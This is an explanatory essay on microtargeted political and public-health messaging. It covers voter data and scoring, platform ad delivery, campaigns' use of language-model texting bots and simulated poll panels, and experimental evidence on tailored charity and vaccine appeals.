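# Microtargeted political and public-interest messages, and the ethics of automating personalised persuasion

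## How campaigns and public bodies target messages

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose who receives a message, what the message says, or both. Political parties use it to find supporters who might not vote. Charities use it to find likely donors, and a health department might use it to advertise a vaccine to the parents of infants. The data can include facts, such as a date of birth, and inferences, such as a social media company's guess that somebody likes country music.

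Targeting covers three steps that people often confuse. *Audience selection* is choosing who should receive a message. *Tailoring*, which many writers call personalisation, is changing what the message says to suit the recipient's known or inferred traits. *Ad delivery* is an online platform's automated choice of which eligible people see an advertisement. A council that posts the same letter about heating grants to every resident over 70 has selected an audience but has not tailored the message. Tailoring without selection is easiest to find in experiments. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, an AI system that writes text in response to instructions, fit political messages to the traits each participant had reported. The participants were not chosen for being easy to persuade.

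Audience selection, tailoring and delivery need separate treatment because people object to different things in each. The complaint that campaigns ignore unlikely voters is about audience selection, while the complaint that an advertisement plays on a reader's known fears is about tailoring. Delivery differs because it can leave out a group that no campaigner meant to leave out.

Campaigns targeted messages on paper before they did so online. Direct-mail firms were modelling consumer data at least a decade before political campaigns did, according to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014). Campaign planners then judged voters by party, by how their precinct had voted, and by tags such as "2 of 4 voter", meaning someone who had voted in two of the last four general elections. Once computing became cheap, presidential campaigns began to model individual voters. George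 W. Bush's 2004 campaign used customer records and voter lists, and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign added extensive surveys. Even so, online advertising took less than 1.7 per cent of political advertising budgets in 2012, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). Facebook changed who could target voters this way, because it mined the data itself and sold the result as a service. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of an advertisement in a day, and in 2018 the story of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had built psychological profiles from Facebook data, made microtargeting notorious.

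### What campaigns know about voters

An American campaign starts from the voter file, the official list of registered voters that nearly every state keeps. It holds names, addresses, dates of birth and often phone numbers. The file also shows whether a person voted in each past election and by what method, but not whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. Some states also publish party registration or race.

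Analysts then attach census figures on the neighbourhood's average income, education and household size, and precinct returns, which show how the neighbours voted. Campaigns mainly buy current phone numbers from commercial data firms, since a volunteer reaches 10 to 15 people an hour by phone and only two to four by knocking on doors. Other consumer data, such as magazine subscriptions and car purchases, are expensive and cover few people. Nickerson, who directed experiments for Obama's 2012 campaign, and Rogers report that most such variables add nothing to a prediction once the model includes past behaviour. Income, for instance, helps to predict turnout only if the model leaves out whether the person voted last time.

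People provide much of the other useful data themselves when they donate, volunteer, sign petitions, or tell a canvasser which way they lean. A supporter who opens the campaign's emails about taxes twice as often as its other emails reveals an interest in taxes without being asked.

Hersh (2015), in *Hacking the Electorate*, makes the fullest case that public records matter most. He studied campaigns' databases and surveyed thousands of campaign workers. He argues that campaigns deal with "perceived voters", rows in a spreadsheet that may match the real person badly, and that public-records law largely determines what those rows contain. His best example is the Obama campaign's effort to mobilise people under 25. Because age is a public record in nearly every state, the campaign could find a twenty-year-old woman in rural Ohio. Without birth dates, it might have focused on college towns and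 mobilised different people. Education and views on foreign wars also correlated with support for Obama, but the campaign could not use them in the same way because no list existed of who held an advanced degree or opposed a war.

By the same logic, Hersh expects campaigns to approach individuals in states where the voter file shows party or race, and elsewhere to target neighbourhoods where likely supporters cluster. He also found evidence that politicians write record-keeping laws with campaigns' use of the data in mind. Congressional offices link constituents' requests for help to the same databases, and the federal government has used the databases to estimate the racial make-up of voters who lack photo identification when judging whether voter identification laws were legal.

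Hersh's evidence comes mostly from doorstep, telephone and postal campaigning. Platforms hold different data: what users enter in their profiles, what they click and "like", who their friends are, and part of what they do on other websites and apps. Advertisers never see this data and instead pick from categories the platform has inferred. Facebook offered more than 50,000 interests when Sapiezynski and colleagues did their work. Advertisers can also upload a list of names, emails or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts (a "custom audience"), or ask for other users who resemble those on the list (a "lookalike audience").

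Many of the inferences are wrong, but they can still help advertisers reach a particular group. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the users Facebook listed as interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* were mainly Black. They guess that Facebook had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Few of these users may care about the film, but an advertiser who selects the interest still reaches a largely Black audience. By the 2022 midterm elections, Facebook had removed its explicit categories for ethnicity and political affiliation, but the researchers showed that political advertisers in those elections spent millions of dollars on interests that could stand in for them.

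### How European data differ

European parties mostly work with less detailed lists. In Germany a party can ask the local population register for names and addresses in the six months before an election, but it may select people only by age. *Information from the civil register*, a notice from the small Black Forest municipality of Gutach, gives the example of everyone aged 18 to 25. The party receives each person's first name, surname, any doctoral degree and current address, but not their birthday. Residents may object in advance, and under the rules in the Hessian Ministry of the Interior and Sport's *Providing information to political parties and voter groups*, the party must delete the data within a month of the vote. These lists don't show who voted last time, which is the most useful item in an American file. Hungary also lets parties have register data for direct campaigning, and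 its National Election Office requires them to delete it.

Commercial data fill the gap only coarsely. European Interest, citing German press reports, said that two parties bought data from a Deutsche Post subsidiary before the 2017 election. The firm said it sold statistical probabilities for "microcells" averaging 6.6 households, never for a single address. Canvassers could use such data to choose promising streets but not individual voters.

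Kruschinski and Haller (2017) interviewed experts for *Restrictions on data-driven political micro-targeting in Germany* and found that budgets, party structures and the knowledge of individual campaign leaders limited the practice, as well as the law. Kefford, Dommett and colleagues (2023) studied six advanced democracies in *Data Driven Campaigning and Democratic Disruption* and concluded that most parties lack the capacity for the intensive methods people associate with data-driven campaigning. Accounts that rely on American presidential races with very large budgets, including this one, may therefore overstate what most parties can do. Simpler uses of data are still routine. A British party official told Dommett (2025) that "all serious campaigns are data-driven" and probably had been since about 2012.

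### From records to scores

A campaign cannot survey every voter, so it surveys some and predicts how the others would answer. Harvard's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections* describes the usual procedure. A firm asks some of the people on the voter file whether they will vote and for whom. It trains a statistical model on their answers and the file's existing data about them, then applies the model to everyone the survey missed. Each voter gets a turnout score and a support score, typically from 0 to 100.

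A support score of 70 means that about 70 of every 100 people with that score would prefer the candidate. Because the score describes the group, a voter who scores 50 may be a committed partisan, rather than undecided, whose records contain nothing that helps predict their preference.

Turnout is easier to predict than support because there are records of whether people voted. Slate's *Victory Lab* (2012) reported that Obama's analysts found past voting to be the most useful predictor. Campaigns can identify their own supporters with more confidence than their opponent's, because they know who their own donors and volunteers are but not who their opponent's are.

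The two scores belong together because the value of an extra voter depends on how likely that person is to support the campaign. If a share *s* of a group supports the campaign and the rest oppose it, each extra person from that group who votes adds, on average, *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, to the campaign's margin. The gain is 0.6 of a vote with 80 per cent support and zero with 50 per cent. With 30 per cent, the campaign loses an average of 0.4 of a vote for every person it brings to the polls.

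Some campaigns also score people on responsiveness, which is how much a message is likely to sway them. To build this score, they send the message to a random part of a sample, poll everyone in the sample, and look for the kinds of people whose answers differ most between those who received it and those who did not. Nickerson and Rogers call such prediction difficult, and Hersh (2015), in *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files*, notes that public records contain little information about who is persuadable. Campaigns can therefore predict fairly well who will vote, less well who supports them, and least well who can be persuaded.

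### How four traits change a climate message

A campaign may rewrite its message for different parts of its audience. For example, a climate group's generic message, sent unchanged to everybody, might ask people to support clean energy because it cuts pollution. Advertisements collected from Meta's platforms for *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2024) suggest how the group might change that message for each audience trait.

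- **Age.** For readers of 18 to 24 the request becomes a role. One advertisement invited young adults to become ambassadors for an organisation called The Climate Initiative.
- **Gender.** An advertisement that reached women spoke of pollution from home electricity and asked for a pledge for their children's future.
- **Location.** A version for the countryside can talk about heating. One advertisement, shown to men, promoted propane as a clean fuel for rural homes, which would mean little to someone in a city flat.
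- **Interests.** People who fish could get the line, from another advertisement in the collection, that wind turbines create new habitats for fish.

The advertiser changes more than the tone, asking the young reader and the mother to do different things for different reasons. A woman without children may also get the mother's version, because the advertiser knows her sex but is guessing that she has children.

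The evidence for whom advertisers meant to reach is indirect, because Meta's public archive showed who saw an advertisement but not whom the advertiser had chosen. Islam and Goldwasser therefore started with 21,372 climate advertisements and kept the 227 that only one gender or one age group had seen. Some of those audiences may have resulted from how the platform delivered the advertisements rather than from the advertisers' choices.

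### One campaign from list to screen

In a hypothetical example, a campaign in an American county wants voters to approve a tax for new bus routes. It obtains the voter file of 100,000 people, surveys 2,000 of them, and uses their answers to build a model that scores the other 98,000 on support for the tax. In total, 40,000 people score 70 or above, 30,000 score between 30 and 70, and 30,000 score below 30.

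The campaign does not contact the lowest group. Among the 40,000 likely supporters, 25,000 vote at almost every election and need no reminder, while 5,000 almost never vote and seem a poor use of money. The campaign sends a reminder to the other 10,000, who vote sometimes. If their average support is 80 per cent and the reminder raises turnout by two percentage points, 200 more people vote, 160 for the tax and 40 against, a net gain of 120 votes. The same reminder to 10,000 people with average support of 50 per cent would also add 200 voters, but they would split evenly and produce no net gain.

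Among the 30,000 in the middle, the campaign picks the 20,000 who are likely to vote and tries to persuade them. It has now selected 30,000 people in total and will not contact the other 70,000.

The campaign then tailors its message by age, using the voter file. The 10,000 people in the persuasion group who are 60 or over get a version about getting to hospital without a car, and the 10,000 younger people get one about the cost of commuting.

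The campaign then uploads both lists to a social media platform, which matches each list to 6,000 accounts. (This stage would differ in the European Union, where Meta has stopped carrying political advertisements. *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025) attributed that decision to the burden of new EU rules.) The budget is enough to reach about 3,000 people with each version. The campaign asks the platform to optimise for clicks but does not choose which people on each list see the advertisement.

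An auction determines which advertisement appears each time a space opens on somebody's screen. Instagram, which Meta owns, explains on its help pages that the system gives every eligible advertisement a total value score. The score combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and a measure of the advertisement's quality. The advertisement with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more.

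Ignoring quality, an advertisement's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. The bus campaign bids $2 for a click, and Ana and Ben are both on its list of people over 60. The system estimates a 3 per cent chance that Ana will click and a 1 per cent chance that Ben will, so the campaign's advertisement scores 6 cents for Ana and 2 cents for Ben. A shoe shop bids $1, with an estimated chance of 4 per cent for each of them, so its advertisement scores 4 cents for both. Ana therefore sees the bus advertisement, but Ben sees the shoe advertisement, even though the campaign bid twice as much as the shop and had named him on its list.

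### Why a broad request can reach a narrow audience

If people like Ana tend to live in town and vote for one party, while people like Ben tend to live further out and vote for the other, the audience will be unbalanced even though the campaign's list was balanced. This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it, because ranking people by predicted response skews the audience whenever the predictions differ between groups. They often will for political messages, since people tend to click on what they already agree with.

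Price adds to the effect, because Facebook has told advertisers that it subsidises relevant advertisements in its auctions. A campaign therefore pays less to reach people whom the system expects to respond than to reach others, and if its budget is small, it may reach only the people who cost less. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought political advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting and budgets for *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), and found that the content alone could change which party's voters saw them.

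According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the system also uses the advertiser's stated goal to decide who gets an advertisement, so asking for clicks and asking for reach can produce different audiences from the same list. Asking for reach does not fully prevent skewed delivery, which Ali and colleagues also found under that setting.

The more broadly a campaign targets a message, the more the platform decides who sees it. If a campaign can afford to reach 5,000 people and targets 6,000, the auction leaves out one in six. If it targets a million, the auction picks one in 200, and the platform's predictions have far more influence on who is chosen. Rules that forbid narrow targeting therefore shift some of the selection from the campaign to the platform. Meta has also been shifting selection to its own system, for its own reasons. Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, a page for developers updated in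 June 2026, states that when an advertiser's goal is clicks, among many others, the system automatically looks beyond the interests and lookalike audiences the advertiser picked. The advertiser's exclusions and limits on location, age and gender still apply.

A campaign may not notice any of this. When Ali and colleagues ran their tests, Facebook's reports to advertisers broke down audiences by age, gender and location, but not by political leaning. The researchers worked around this by uploading lists of Democrats from one set of North Carolina media markets and Republicans from another, so that they could infer party from location.

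## How language models write and send tailored messages

A campaign that has a voter's phone number can text that person directly, without depending on a platform's ad auction. In the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of American campaigns connected language models to their texting services and let the models hold conversations with voters. Campaigns also use the models to draft messages, tailor them to voters' records and sort the replies.

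### From drafting to conversation

The county campaign for new bus routes wrote two versions of its advertisement, one for each age group. If it had also divided people by sex, by town or country and by ten interests, it would have needed 80 versions. Few county campaigns would have their staff write that many. A language model can draft all 80 in minutes, and somebody can still read them before they go out.

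Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, was using AI to automatically create hundreds of advertisement variants for its clients, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. AI can save less labour than one might expect from such numbers. Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, claimed that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals in the 2024 elections by a third.

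To tailor a message to one person, the system gives the model that person's record along with the campaign's material. The record might include the person's age, neighbourhood, past donations and an interest the campaign has inferred, and the model chooses an argument and wording to match. This step doesn't correct errors in the record, so a woman wrongly listed as a mother can still get a message that addresses her as one, even though it was written individually for her.

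Language models can also answer voters' replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* described how Convos, a company that launched in 2025, does this. The client supplies biographies, policies and event details. The AI agent sends a short opening text, then uses that material to answer replies. Each time a voter writes, a system of this kind typically gives the model the conversation so far, the campaign's material and its instructions, and the model uses them to write the next message. Mitchell's *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (2026) reports that IONCandidate, a rival product launched in June 2026, replies in the candidate's own voice and hands sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff.

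Convos co-founder Tom Carroll told a reporter that it differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. That limits what the bot can draw on, but nobody at the campaign approves its individual replies. Staff can read 80 drafts before they go out, but they cannot check every reply in thousands of live conversations, so they approve the source material and the instructions instead.

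In the last step, campaigns turn the conversations into data. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI telephone caller named Ashley, and her staff could go through the transcripts for common themes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Software now does more of this analysis. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos shows campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most. Campaigns also use AI to analyse conversations between human canvassers and voters. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), published by the progressive investment fund Higher Ground Labs, describes canvassing programmes that use AI summaries of these conversations to better choose whom to persuade.

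Suppose a 67-year-old man replies to the bus campaign's text about getting to hospital, saying that he still drives but his wife gave up her licence last year. The bot can tell him at once which route would stop at the hospital. The campaign can also store the fact about his wife and mention her appointments in a text in the last week before the vote.

### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the bot takes over when the voter answers (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos seems to be an exception, because its agent sends the first text.

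Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message invited questions about Taylor's record and introduced the sender as a "virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9 per cent, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but these figures don't show whether the bot contributed.

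Figures from Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, look higher. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, told Javaid that by July 2026 the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is 0.8 to 1.2 conversations per 100 texts, yet the same report puts the share of people who respond at 5 to 10 per cent.

Repeat texts could explain the gap. If the firm counts each person who replied as one conversation, a response rate of 5 to 10 per cent implies that it contacted about 200,000 to 600,000 people and sent each about four to twelve texts. Alternatively, the firm may count only long exchanges. It reported that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond go on to ten or more texts, or 0.5 to 2 per cent of everyone contacted, a range that includes the 1 per cent figure. Without a definition of "conversation", it is hard to say which explanation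 is right. Wisconsin's 0.9 per cent is easier to interpret because it counts everyone who replied.

Andrew Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, argued in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that the hard part of sending 100,000 messages is handling the 20,000 replies. At the Wisconsin rate, 100,000 messages would bring about 900 replies. Missey also argued that a request to donate or volunteer works better after a few friendly exchanges than in the first message, which is plausible, but he gave no figures. Santalucia said that a few of the people who reply talk to his firm's agent for hours.

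Nobody knows how many campaigns used these bots. Carroll said Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, hoped for more than 100 in 2026, and had about half that number by July. Vendors say their clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they cannot predict how the public will react. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, did speak openly. He told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his team used the bots so that voters would feel heard.

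Vendors and campaigns appear to have published no results from the bots since the vote on 3 November. Two weeks after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reviewed research on general chatbots, which voters consult on their own initiative. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that most chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, with consistently lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. That difference is relevant to campaign bots because Carroll advertises replies "in any language". A campaign's bot has narrower material and may make fewer mistakes, but a vendor would need to test that separately in each language it offers.

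Schneier on Security's foreign examples have more to do with informing people than winning their votes. Kenyan protesters built chatbots in 2024 to spread information about a disputed finance bill, and a Belgian trade union uses AI to sort the hundreds of emails its members send each day.

### Testing messages on simulated voters

Campaigns can also test a message on a simulated panel before any voter sees it. In this method, also called synthetic or silicon sampling, a language model plays the part of survey respondents. The operator describes an imaginary person, such as a 52-year-old suburban Republican woman, and asks the model how she would answer. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of imaginary people, in proportions that match the electorate, produces results that look like a poll's.

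Republican campaigns have used panels from the company Aaru to gauge opinion and predict how voters may respond to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Users told Axios that the panels are much faster and cheaper than polling. Together with automatic drafting, they would let the bus campaign write and rank its 80 versions in an afternoon without surveying any county residents.

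It is doubtful that the ranking would be any good. The polling company Verasight ran a test on 14 competitive Senate races in 2026 and published it after the election as *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Verasight created 1,000 imaginary voters per state and, five weeks before election day, used a GPT-6 model to estimate how each would vote. The simulation's error on the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, a type of average that gives extra weight to big misses. The simulation had the correct winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls had the correct winner in 10.

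The simulated voters did not fail badly, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. The simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between demographic groups but understated their size. Campaigns write separate versions of a message because they expect groups to respond differently, so a campaign that relied on such a panel could miss a version that works well for one group. The errors were also largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups that include many of the people a campaign most wants to persuade or mobilise.

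Two campaign strategists nonetheless predicted at a Harvard event in September 2026 that pollsters would test messages on simulated panels standing in for voters who shun politics or rarely answer the phone (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure*). Verasight tested forecasts of votes, so its results do not settle how well a panel predicts reactions to a message. The burden is on the sellers to show that their panels predict these reactions well. A more basic objection, made by the consultant Allen Porter in Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), is that no voter gave the answer, even if it is correct. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told the New Statesman (2026) that combining simulated respondents with real ones is better established than replacing them.

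### Who adopts these tools and who refuses

Republican political consultants use AI more than Democratic ones. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), and 64 per cent of the Republicans used AI for work every day, compared with 49 per cent of the Democrats. A year earlier the shares were 44 and 28 per cent, so daily use rose by about 20 percentage points in both groups and the gap barely changed.

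These numbers cover every use of AI, and most of that use is internal office work. Members named drafting proposals and summarising documents as valuable more often than writing emails or texts for the public. Only 13 per cent were using tools that carry out several steps on their own. The party gap in overall AI use may therefore not reflect a similar gap in the use of texting bots. Daniels, Defend Our Courts and Parsi were all on the Democratic side, while a Republican operative told Axios in the spring that AI agents that would persuade voters by phone were still to come.

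A much smaller survey, of 68 campaign professionals, suggests that the parties also differ in how they manage the tools. In Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, 71 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats used AI to draft emails, fundraising copy and speeches, but 32 per cent of Democrats had a formal AI policy, compared with 10 per cent of Republicans. These percentages are imprecise because the survey included only about 30 people from each party.

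Wilson attributes Democrats' caution about AI to its environmental footprint and its effect on jobs and unions, which are awkward subjects for their party. Privacy is another worry. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but permits Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis.

Some texting companies refuse to sell conversational bots. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid he does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though he accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers. He said a disclaimer would make a bot "a lot better" but would defeat the original purpose of this kind of texting, which was to connect campaigns with voters at a grassroots level. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, objects on practical grounds, because a bot may give false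 information and a hostile user can lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

Both men sell a competing service, so they have a commercial interest in refusing. Rifkin's worry is still hard to dismiss because of how the bots work. If nobody reads a reply before it goes out, the voter may be the first person to notice that it is wrong. Justice's objection would apply even if the bot never made a mistake. Missey responds that Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the opening text (some states now require this), and that some people talk longer when they know. He described the evidence for longer conversations as anecdotal.

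Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns is more sceptical of the channel than of the bot, saying that AI "is not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate".

### How AI video advertisements differ

Campaigns also use the same technology to fabricate videos, which is a separate use from tailoring messages. In the 2026 Republican primary for the Senate in Texas, Ken Paxton released an AI-generated video of his opponent John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Cornyn replied with one that showed Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses. Such videos are mostly generic messages, because campaigns broadcast them unchanged. Viewers may be deceived about whether a scene happened, but they all see the same one, and Paxton and Cornyn could each watch the other's video and answer it. The two uses overlap when a firm generates hundreds of variants of an advertisement and shows them to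 different audiences.

### What is new in kind

Fully individual campaigns do not exist yet. At the Harvard event, Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, predicted that a strategist will eventually press a button and send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns", though probably not by 2028. Texting bots in 2026 already do something close to this for the few people who reply.

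A campaign that uses a language model can send a voter a message that nobody else sees. Outsiders had some chance of seeing some of the many advertisement variants that Donald Trump's campaign ran in 2016, but a journalist or an opponent will see a bot's reply to one voter only if that voter shares it or the campaign releases the transcript. Doorstep conversations are also private, but a volunteer can hold only one at a time, and the campaign does not control every word.

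The second change is speed. Carroll promises an answer within 30 seconds, and the system can answer thousands of people at once. This removes the staffing limit that once made long conversations rare, though how much it lowers the cost of persuading a voter is a separate question.

The bots also collect information that public records mostly lack, because people may explain in conversation what would change their mind. Aaron Sheeks, the founder of aKillion, overstated the value of these replies when he said, in an announcement by its partner Subtext, that candidates can now "collect real polling data automatically". The people who answer have selected themselves, and in Wisconsin about 99 in every 100 did not answer. But a reply can reveal more about an individual than anything in the voter file. The man who mentioned his wife's licence was asking about a bus, and he may not have expected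 the campaign to keep what he wrote.

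## The case for tailored messages in politics, health and charity

Supporters of tailored messages base much of their case on exchanges like the one in which the man told the bus campaign about his wife's licence. He revealed something private, but he also got an answer that a leaflet about the new tax might not have given him.

### What supporters claim

Microtargeting could match what campaigns talk about to what voters care about, and it could draw more people into politics. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2018) lists both among the practice's promises, alongside its threats to democracy. Most people give politics little time and care strongly about only a few issues, but a generic message has to lead with themes that suit the average voter. Someone whose main concern is disability benefits or fishing quotas may hear nothing about it during a campaign, even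 though every party has a policy on it. A tailored message can put that policy first.

The case for tailoring is strongest when a message tells people about something that applies to them and not to most others. Few would object to a council that writes about heating grants only to residents who can claim one. The case is weaker when a campaign promotes the same candidate to everyone and changes only the reason it gives for supporting them.

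Some people also miss public messages because they cannot read them. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a study of South Asians, argues for reaching ethnic minorities with multilingual chatbots that read text aloud to people with low literacy. A health department could rarely afford staff to do this in every language its residents speak. A language model makes it cheap, provided somebody checks the answers in each language.

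Supporters add that targeting can reach people campaigns used to overlook, such as the young woman in rural Ohio in Hersh's example. Yet the bus campaign used the same kind of data to skip most of the county's voters. The argument therefore supports targeting only when campaigns use data to add people to their lists.

Cost matters most to small organisations. Between 2021 and 2022 the Asociación Mexicana de Vacunología, a vaccination association, ran five campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook and Instagram. Muñoz Cordero, Romero Feregrino and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* that the first cost $14,800 and reached 18.3 million people, or less than a tenth of a cent per person. Facebook gave the association advertising credits, which most charities would not get, but even at full price few other channels reach people nearly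 as cheaply. A small party gains less than a charity, because its larger rivals can buy the same advertisements and more of them.

The last claim is that campaigns can now learn people's concerns from the questions they ask. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave Chinese parents a chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind almost all cervical cancer. The parents asked it 16,950 questions, which two public health experts sorted by hand. Nearly nine in ten users had asked about safety or side effects, and about seven in ten about the right age and who was eligible. Many also asked what the vaccine cost and how to book it. A health office that had only printed leaflets would not have known which of these concerns was most common, or that some parents mainly needed to know the price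 and when they could get an appointment.

### Donation appeals by people and by GPT-4.5

Charity is a useful test of persuasion because donating means giving something up. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants in the final analysis, on appeals for six real American cancer research charities. People and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals as social media posts of up to 280 characters. Every participant saw six posts on one page, three by the model and three by people, without knowing who had written which. Each also had a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities.

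Of the three posts from each source, one was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age group, sex, political leaning and religiosity, and one was falsely tailored to someone opposite on all four traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post meant for young, left-leaning women who were not religious.

In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. To give the human side a better chance in the second, the researchers hired 164 ordinary Americans, asked them to write the tailored posts for people like themselves, and promised $10 to the writers of the ten posts that raised the most. They reused the model's posts from the first experiment.

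The model's posts raised more than the human posts in both experiments, though the average difference was only a fraction of a cent per post. In the first experiment, the model's posts averaged 1.42 cents and the human posts 1.27 cents, a gain of about 12 per cent. In the second, the averages were 1.33 and 1.05 cents, a gain of about 27 per cent. Gains of that size would matter to a large charity if they held up outside the laboratory.

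Tailoring gave a less consistent result. In the second experiment, tailored posts received 1.37 cents on average, generic posts 1.11 and falsely tailored posts 1.10. In the first, tailored posts did no better than generic ones. The clearest difference was that participants who donated gave falsely tailored posts a share of their donations 3.8 percentage points smaller than the share they gave correctly tailored ones. Even that difference is fragile, because the overall effect of tailoring fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers reanalysed the donations as shares of each person's total.

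Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked in the second experiment because the human writers knew their audience. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's posts were the same in both experiments, and in the second the gain from tailoring was, if anything, statistically clearer for the model's posts than for the human ones. The gain was not significant for either set of posts alone. Chance may account for some of the difference between the two experiments.

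Participants' ratings of the posts also poorly matched how much money they gave. In the second experiment, they rated the model's generic posts 4.94 and its tailored posts 4.93 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, even though they gave more money to the tailored posts. They rated the model's falsely tailored posts lower, at 4.55.

For a fundraiser, the practical advice from Caffier and colleagues is to send a generic appeal if the data are in doubt. This advice would apply to the woman without children who receives an advertisement for mothers. Her case is milder than those in the experiments, because the false posts were wrong about nearly everything to do with the reader, while a real database may be wrong about one trait.

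A bigger difference from real fundraising is that each participant divided one small bonus, provided by the researchers, among posts of every kind. The results show which posts received a larger share, but not whether better posts increase total giving. If all six charities had used the model, much of its advantage might have cancelled out. The model beat behavioural scientists and members of the public, but it was not tested against the professional fundraisers a big charity would hire.

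### Vaccine advertisements on social media

Public health bodies have tested their messages on a far larger scale. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomised experiments that 174 organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people in 15 languages. In each experiment the platform withheld the advertisements from a random group of users, then asked some people in both groups a survey question, such as how safe they thought the vaccine was.

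The share of favourable answers rose by 0.55 percentage points, from about 56 per cent. Across 2.1 billion people, that is about 11.6 million who changed their answer, at a cost of $3.41 each. The effect was so small that it was hard to detect in any single experiment. Of the 819 experiments, 99 gave a statistically significant result, and about 82 would have done so by chance alone.

The largest gain from the advertisements, 1.23 points, was in knowing where to get vaccinated. The estimated gain in willingness to get vaccinated was 0.1 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The campaigns seem to have informed people more than they persuaded them, which gives some support to the claim that targeted messages can simply give people useful information.

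Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of $5.68 for each additional vaccination, but they had no records of who got vaccinated. They found that American counties with more favourable survey answers had higher vaccination rates, at about 0.6 vaccinations for each favourable answer, and assumed that answers changed by an advertisement would lead to vaccinations at the same rate. That assumption is generous, because somebody whose opinion of the vaccine has just improved may still not book an appointment. One of the researchers was a Meta employee who owned Meta stock, and Meta paid for another's work on the project.

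Two trials that recorded actual behaviour had different results. In one, American doctors and nurses filmed 20-second videos on their phones before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, asking people to stay at home. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, showed the videos to Facebook users in randomly chosen postal areas of 13 states, reaching about 12 million people before the first holiday and 23 million before the second. In counties where more areas received the videos, people travelled about one percentage point less, relative to their normal travel, during the three days leading up to each holiday. On the day itself, the videos had no detectable effect on how many people stayed in. In the areas that received the videos, recorded infections were 3.5 per cent lower over the two weeks that began five days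 after each holiday.

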